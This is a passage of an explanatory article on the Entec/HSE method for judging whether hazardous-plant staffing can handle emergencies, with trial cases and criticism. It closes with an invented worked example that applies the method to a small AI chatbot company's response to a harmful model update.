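2. Phone calls, paperwork, visitors and nuisance alarms don't distract them from real alarms.
3. Any further information they need is easy to find, correct and clear.
4. The control room can reliably reach people out on the plant.
5. Anyone whose help the operators need can arrive in time.
6. During the recovery, somebody else calls the fire brigade and deals with other time-consuming jobs.

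Assessors check these principles by working through eight trees of mostly yes/no questions, three about detecting the problem and five about diagnosing it and recovering. In the first tree they ask whether someone is always in the control room. If not, they compare the longest time the operator could be away with the shortest time in which the emergency could become unrecoverable. They also ask what would happen if he fell over outside. If he relies on a pager, they ask whether it can fail and, if so, whether there is a back-up and whether that can fail too. An operator who has no reliable way of learning about the alarm fails the scenario.

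A claim that equipment won't fail needs evidence, such as test records for a back-up radio, and so does a claim that a person won't make a mistake. Brabazon and Conlin warn that assessors tend to be overconfident about human reliability, and that making a mistake in only one of a thousand attempts at a complex task would be exceptional.

### Eleven ladders

A crew that is physically able to respond may still fail to do so because its members are tired, untrained or afraid of their boss. The second half of the test therefore grades the crew and its managers on eleven ladders. Each ladder runs from poor practice to best practice, with a line marking the lowest acceptable rung.

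On the training ladder, the bottom rung describes a plant where new operators learn the job informally from colleagues. A plant with regular refresher training on major accidents still falls just below the passing line unless each operator also has a personal training plan with assessed steps. To pass one of the two ladders for alertness and fatigue, a plant must limit overtime and monitor each person's hours. The ladder for willingness to act concerns expensive shutdowns. A plant passes only if operators don't fear a reprimand for a shutdown that they felt was justified but that proved unnecessary. To pass the safety management ladder, a site must have a safety committee that investigates problems and follows up on its decisions.

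Assessors start at the lowest level and stop at the first one the plant doesn't fully meet. A plant that runs superb simulator exercises but gives new staff no proper induction therefore stays near the bottom. Assessors don't calculate a total score, because a good mark for procedures could then hide a bad one for fatigue.

### One operator at Site A

The best-documented failure comes from one of the method's trials, at a chemical works called Site A in *Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and Brabazon, 2001). The works held large quantities of two toxic gases. In one unit, which diluted chemicals in batches, a single operator per shift watched the control-room screens, worked the equipment outside and loaded tankers a few minutes up the road. His supervisor went home at 4 p.m. The nearest colleague, who ran another plant alone, was about five minutes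 away.

The assessors tested the arrangement against two emergencies, both of which had happened there within the previous two years. In the first, a pipe joint leaked toxic gas at night while the wind blew towards the road. The arrangement failed because the operator might be outside when an alarm sounded, and if the gas overcame him, nobody would know. He also had no emergency stop in the control room and had to close the isolation valves by hand on the plant.

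The proposed fixes were mostly equipment. A "man down" alarm would call site security if the operator didn't respond to two warnings, and the control room would get an emergency stop. The assessors also suggested considering cameras, automatic valves and a copy of the unit's screens in another control room that was always staffed.

In the second emergency, a contractor damaged a plastic pipe carrying a toxic chemical during the day. This scenario also failed the assessment because there was no stop button indoors. Another danger discussed was that the contractor might waste time looking for the absent operator instead of phoning security. Two contractors gave the right answer when asked, but the assessors still proposed a notice in the control room and a question in the weekly contractor audits.

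Another operator on each shift could have solved much of this, but the unit had nobody to spare. It shared ten operators with the neighbouring plant. That was the usual five for each round-the-clock post, but they still worked many 12-hour shifts to cover sickness and holidays. Entec could interview only one of them, because the same operator worked 12-hour days throughout the four-day visit. The unit fell below the line on six of the eleven ladders, including the one for training, where the shift pattern left no time to practise for emergencies.

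An earlier hazard study had already proposed the man-down alarm and the stop button, so here the method mainly confirmed known weaknesses. The other two trials covered units with more people. A gas plant with three operators on shift passed all 15 of its scenarios, and another unit at Site A, with about six people on shift, passed all five. That fits the idea that the test detects thin staffing, but three units is a small sample. Brabazon and Conlin also admit that the gas plant's scenarios were too vague for anyone to picture what the operators would do, so its 15 passes are weak evidence.

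### Later use and criticism

Companies soon applied the full method, in at least four cases to judge a planned reorganisation. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), a user guide from a British professional body, describes the method as widely used in hazardous industries and adds a ladder for automated equipment. According to the guide, HSE expects companies to use this method or an equally effective one when they need to show that their staffing is adequate. HSE's *Human factors* page calls it essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change.

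Conlin and O'Meara (2004), in *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*, applied the six principles to an Australian gas plant where an explosion and fire had killed two workers in 1998. Using testimony from the public inquiry, they found that the plant did not fully meet any of the principles. Operators had faced as many as 8,500 alarms in a day. On the morning of the accident, the control-room operator called for help with a failed heater, and his colleague said he would be ten minutes, which was too long. After the fire started, the operator had to run outside to reach the emergency shutdown, and heat and smoke kept him from using the other switches. The case illustrates the method vividly, but it is a weak test because faults are easier to find in a plant after it has burned, and Conlin had helped to develop the method.

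One participant at a seminar for industry called the method "very subjective and dependent on the auditor". Reniers, Dullaert and colleagues, in *Evaluating Safety Critical Staffing Arrangements in the CPI*, consider the method the most important work on the subject, but they find it complicated and object that it leaves out operators outside the control room. They turned the six principles into a shorter checklist. Wright and King (2020), in *Safe staffing levels*, make a similar objection and add that the method doesn't necessarily allow for shift patterns, absences or people leaving.

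The critics are right that the trees centre on one person in a control room. In their trials, Brabazon and Conlin often had to assess the whole shift, and they think the method can be used that way. The ladders also caught some of the strain from long shifts at Site A, which the trees would have missed. The method's popularity with companies and regulators is evidence that it is practical, but not that plants that use it have fewer accidents.

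### A companion app on a Friday evening

Conlin and Brabazon expected the ladders to suit many industries with small changes in wording, and thought the physical assessment could be rebuilt from principles relevant to each industry. The example below does this for an AI company. It is invented and is not the work of Entec or HSE, and all its times, rates and costs are assumptions.

Seven people run a companion chatbot with a million users and $4 million a year in revenue. They rent the underlying model from a supplier. The lead engineer is on call every night because only she can withdraw an update, and she needs the founder's permission to do it. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the company switches all users to the supplier's newest model, and the staff go home. The new version encourages self-harm in 30 conversations an hour.

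A filter flags half of these conversations and raises its usual three false alarms an hour, for a total of 18 alarms an hour. The system messages the lead engineer once it has counted 12 alarms within an hour, which takes about 40 minutes. She is camping this weekend and has no signal until Monday.

A chemical plant usually has a physical point of no return, such as the moment a tank overflows. The chatbot has no single point that applies to every user, because even the first bad reply may be too late for someone. The company therefore has to set its own time limit for responding. Suppose it chooses one hour, during which about 30 harmful conversations would take place. That limit is hard to defend to the families of those 30 people, but a much shorter one would leave too little time for any response that depends on a person.

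The next step is to time the response. Wright and King describe a similar exercise at an industrial site that was closing down, where a shrinking crew had to be able to connect an emergency water supply within an hour.

| Step | Time taken | Finished at |
|---|---|---|
| The filter raises 12 alarms | 40 minutes | Friday, 6.40 p.m. |
| The message reaches someone who can act | 62 hours 20 minutes | Monday, 9 a.m. |
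| The lead engineer traces the harm to the update | 30 minutes | Monday, 9.30 a.m. |
| The founder gives permission | 15 minutes | Monday, 9.45 a.m. |
| She restores the old version by hand | 30 minutes | Monday, 10.15 a.m. |

The harm lasts 64 hours and 15 minutes and reaches about 1,930 conversations. For nearly all of that time, the company is waiting for one person to look at her phone. But it would have failed even if she had been at her laptop, because the other four steps take 1 hour and 55 minutes.

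The six principles help to locate the causes.

| Principle | What the assessors find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant watch | Only the lead engineer receives the alarm | Fail |
| Few distractions | Self-harm alarms arrive among 200 routine messages a day | Fail |
| Usable information | Every stored reply is labelled with the version that wrote it | Pass |
| Reliable communication | Alarms go out through one chat app with no back-up | Fail |
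| Help in time | Nobody else has the access or training to restore the old version | Fail |
| Freedom to concentrate | The lead engineer also has to answer users and call the supplier | Fail |

The company fails five of the six, but that doesn't prove that seven people are too few, because most of the failures come from how the company arranges the work. Six other people could have received the alarm, and at least one of them could have learned to restore the old version. The last failure is closer to a shortage of people, though a colleague could take over the messages to users if somebody woke him.

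The ladders could also reveal a problem with management. Suppose the lead engineer paused a feature one night last spring because of a false alarm, and the founder complained for a week about the cancelled subscriptions. The company would then fall below the line on willingness to act, and even a second engineer with full access might wait until morning to intervene.

### Running the test again

The cheapest fix is to stop releasing updates on Friday evenings, since that costs nothing. If the company had released this one on Monday morning, with the lead engineer at her desk, the harm would have lasted just under two hours instead of 64. This fix doesn't help when the fault appears only after several days or the supplier changes the model itself.

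The company considers three further measures:

- A second person on call receives the alarm if the lead engineer doesn't answer within ten minutes, and has permission in advance to withdraw an update. An allowance of $500 a week comes to $26,000 a year.
- Automatic rollback keeps the old version ready and restores it within five minutes of the twelfth alarm. It costs $10,000 to build and $14,000 a year to run and test.
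- A contracted night service reads the filter's alarms and users' complaints outside office hours. At $30 an hour for 128 hours a week it would cost about $200,000 a year, or $50,000 if four companies share it.

The table gives the time from the release until the harm stops. One column covers the case where the filter doesn't recognise the new version's replies as harmful at all and the company has to rely on complaints.

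| Arrangement | Time to stop the harm | Harmful conversations | Time if the filter misses it | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it is | 64 hours 15 minutes | 1,930 | About 64 hours | None |
| Second person on call | 2 hours | 60 | About 64 hours | $26,000 |
| Automatic rollback | 45 minutes | 23 | About 64 hours | $24,000 |
| Night service that can only phone the lead engineer | 64 hours 15 minutes | 1,930 | About 64 hours | $50,000 |
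| Night service that can also trigger the rollback | 35 minutes | 18 | 2 hours 23 minutes | $74,000 |
| All three measures | 35 minutes | 18 | 2 hours 23 minutes | $100,000 |

A second person on call removes 97% of the harm but still misses the one-hour limit. She needs 20 minutes to respond and get to her laptop, 30 to find the cause and another 30 to restore the old version. Adding a third or fourth person to the rota would not make any of these steps much faster. Automatic rollback meets the limit because the system can remove the fault before anyone understands it, much as the stop button at Site A would have saved the operator a walk to the pump.

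The night service is useless if its staff can only phone a woman who is camping. If they have a button that restores the old version and written permission to press it, they can act ten minutes sooner than the automatic system, because they can judge three bad conversations themselves instead of waiting for twelve alarms. Only they would respond to a complaint on Saturday night if the filter had missed the problem. The figure of 2 hours 23 minutes is based on a second complaint arriving after two hours, which may be optimistic.

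Contracting out the work creates new risks. HSE advises companies that contract out safety-critical work to keep enough expertise to judge whether it is done well, and to plan for the contractor becoming unable or unwilling to do it. A company of seven could check a sample of the night staff's decisions every week, which might take an hour.

Lowering the alarm threshold also makes false rollbacks more likely. A normal hour has three false alarms on average, and chance alone would produce 12 less than once in 10,000 hours. A threshold of six would trigger the automatic rollback 20 minutes sooner, but about one normal hour in 12 would reach it. The system would then withdraw good updates about twice a day, and somebody would soon switch it off.

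On these figures, automatic rollback is the best first purchase because it costs the least and cuts the time to 45 minutes. The night service is worth adding because filters miss some problems. The second person on call does not change the times in the table, but she is needed when there is no old version to restore, for example because the supplier has retired it, and someone has to decide to switch the chatbot off. Together, the three measures cost 2.5% of the company's revenue.

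These results depend on the scenario. If the chatbot had slowly made users more reliant on it over several months, the change might never have triggered 12 alarms in an hour, and a company that had tested only for sudden faults would have passed.

### What an outsider should ask for

A company of seven has time for such an assessment but shouldn't run it alone. Brabazon and Conlin allow 45 minutes for each scenario and an hour for each ladder. Four scenarios and eleven ladders would take 14 hours, or 98 working hours if all seven employees attended. They also want the person leading the assessment to be independent of the operating team and its managers. In a company this small, that person has to be an outsider, and should choose at least one of the emergencies.

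An investor, regulator or business customer who can't arrange a full assessment could ask for this evidence instead:

- The timed record of a recent drill, held at night or at a weekend without warning, in which someone other than the founder withdrew an update. This is the best single item, because a company can easily write a convincing procedure that nobody has ever tried.
- The same timings for the last real incident, starting from the first harmful reply and not from when the staff noticed it.
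- A list of safety jobs that only one person can do. Wright and King call these people "singletons" and suggest tracking their number, along with overtime and unfinished work.
- The on-call rota for the past three months, with the calls that nobody answered.
- The filter's error rates, including how much harm it misses, and the age of the oldest unread user report.
- The contract with any outside service, showing what its staff may switch off without asking.
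- An example of an employee delaying or withdrawing a release on weak evidence, and an account from that employee of how the founder reacted.
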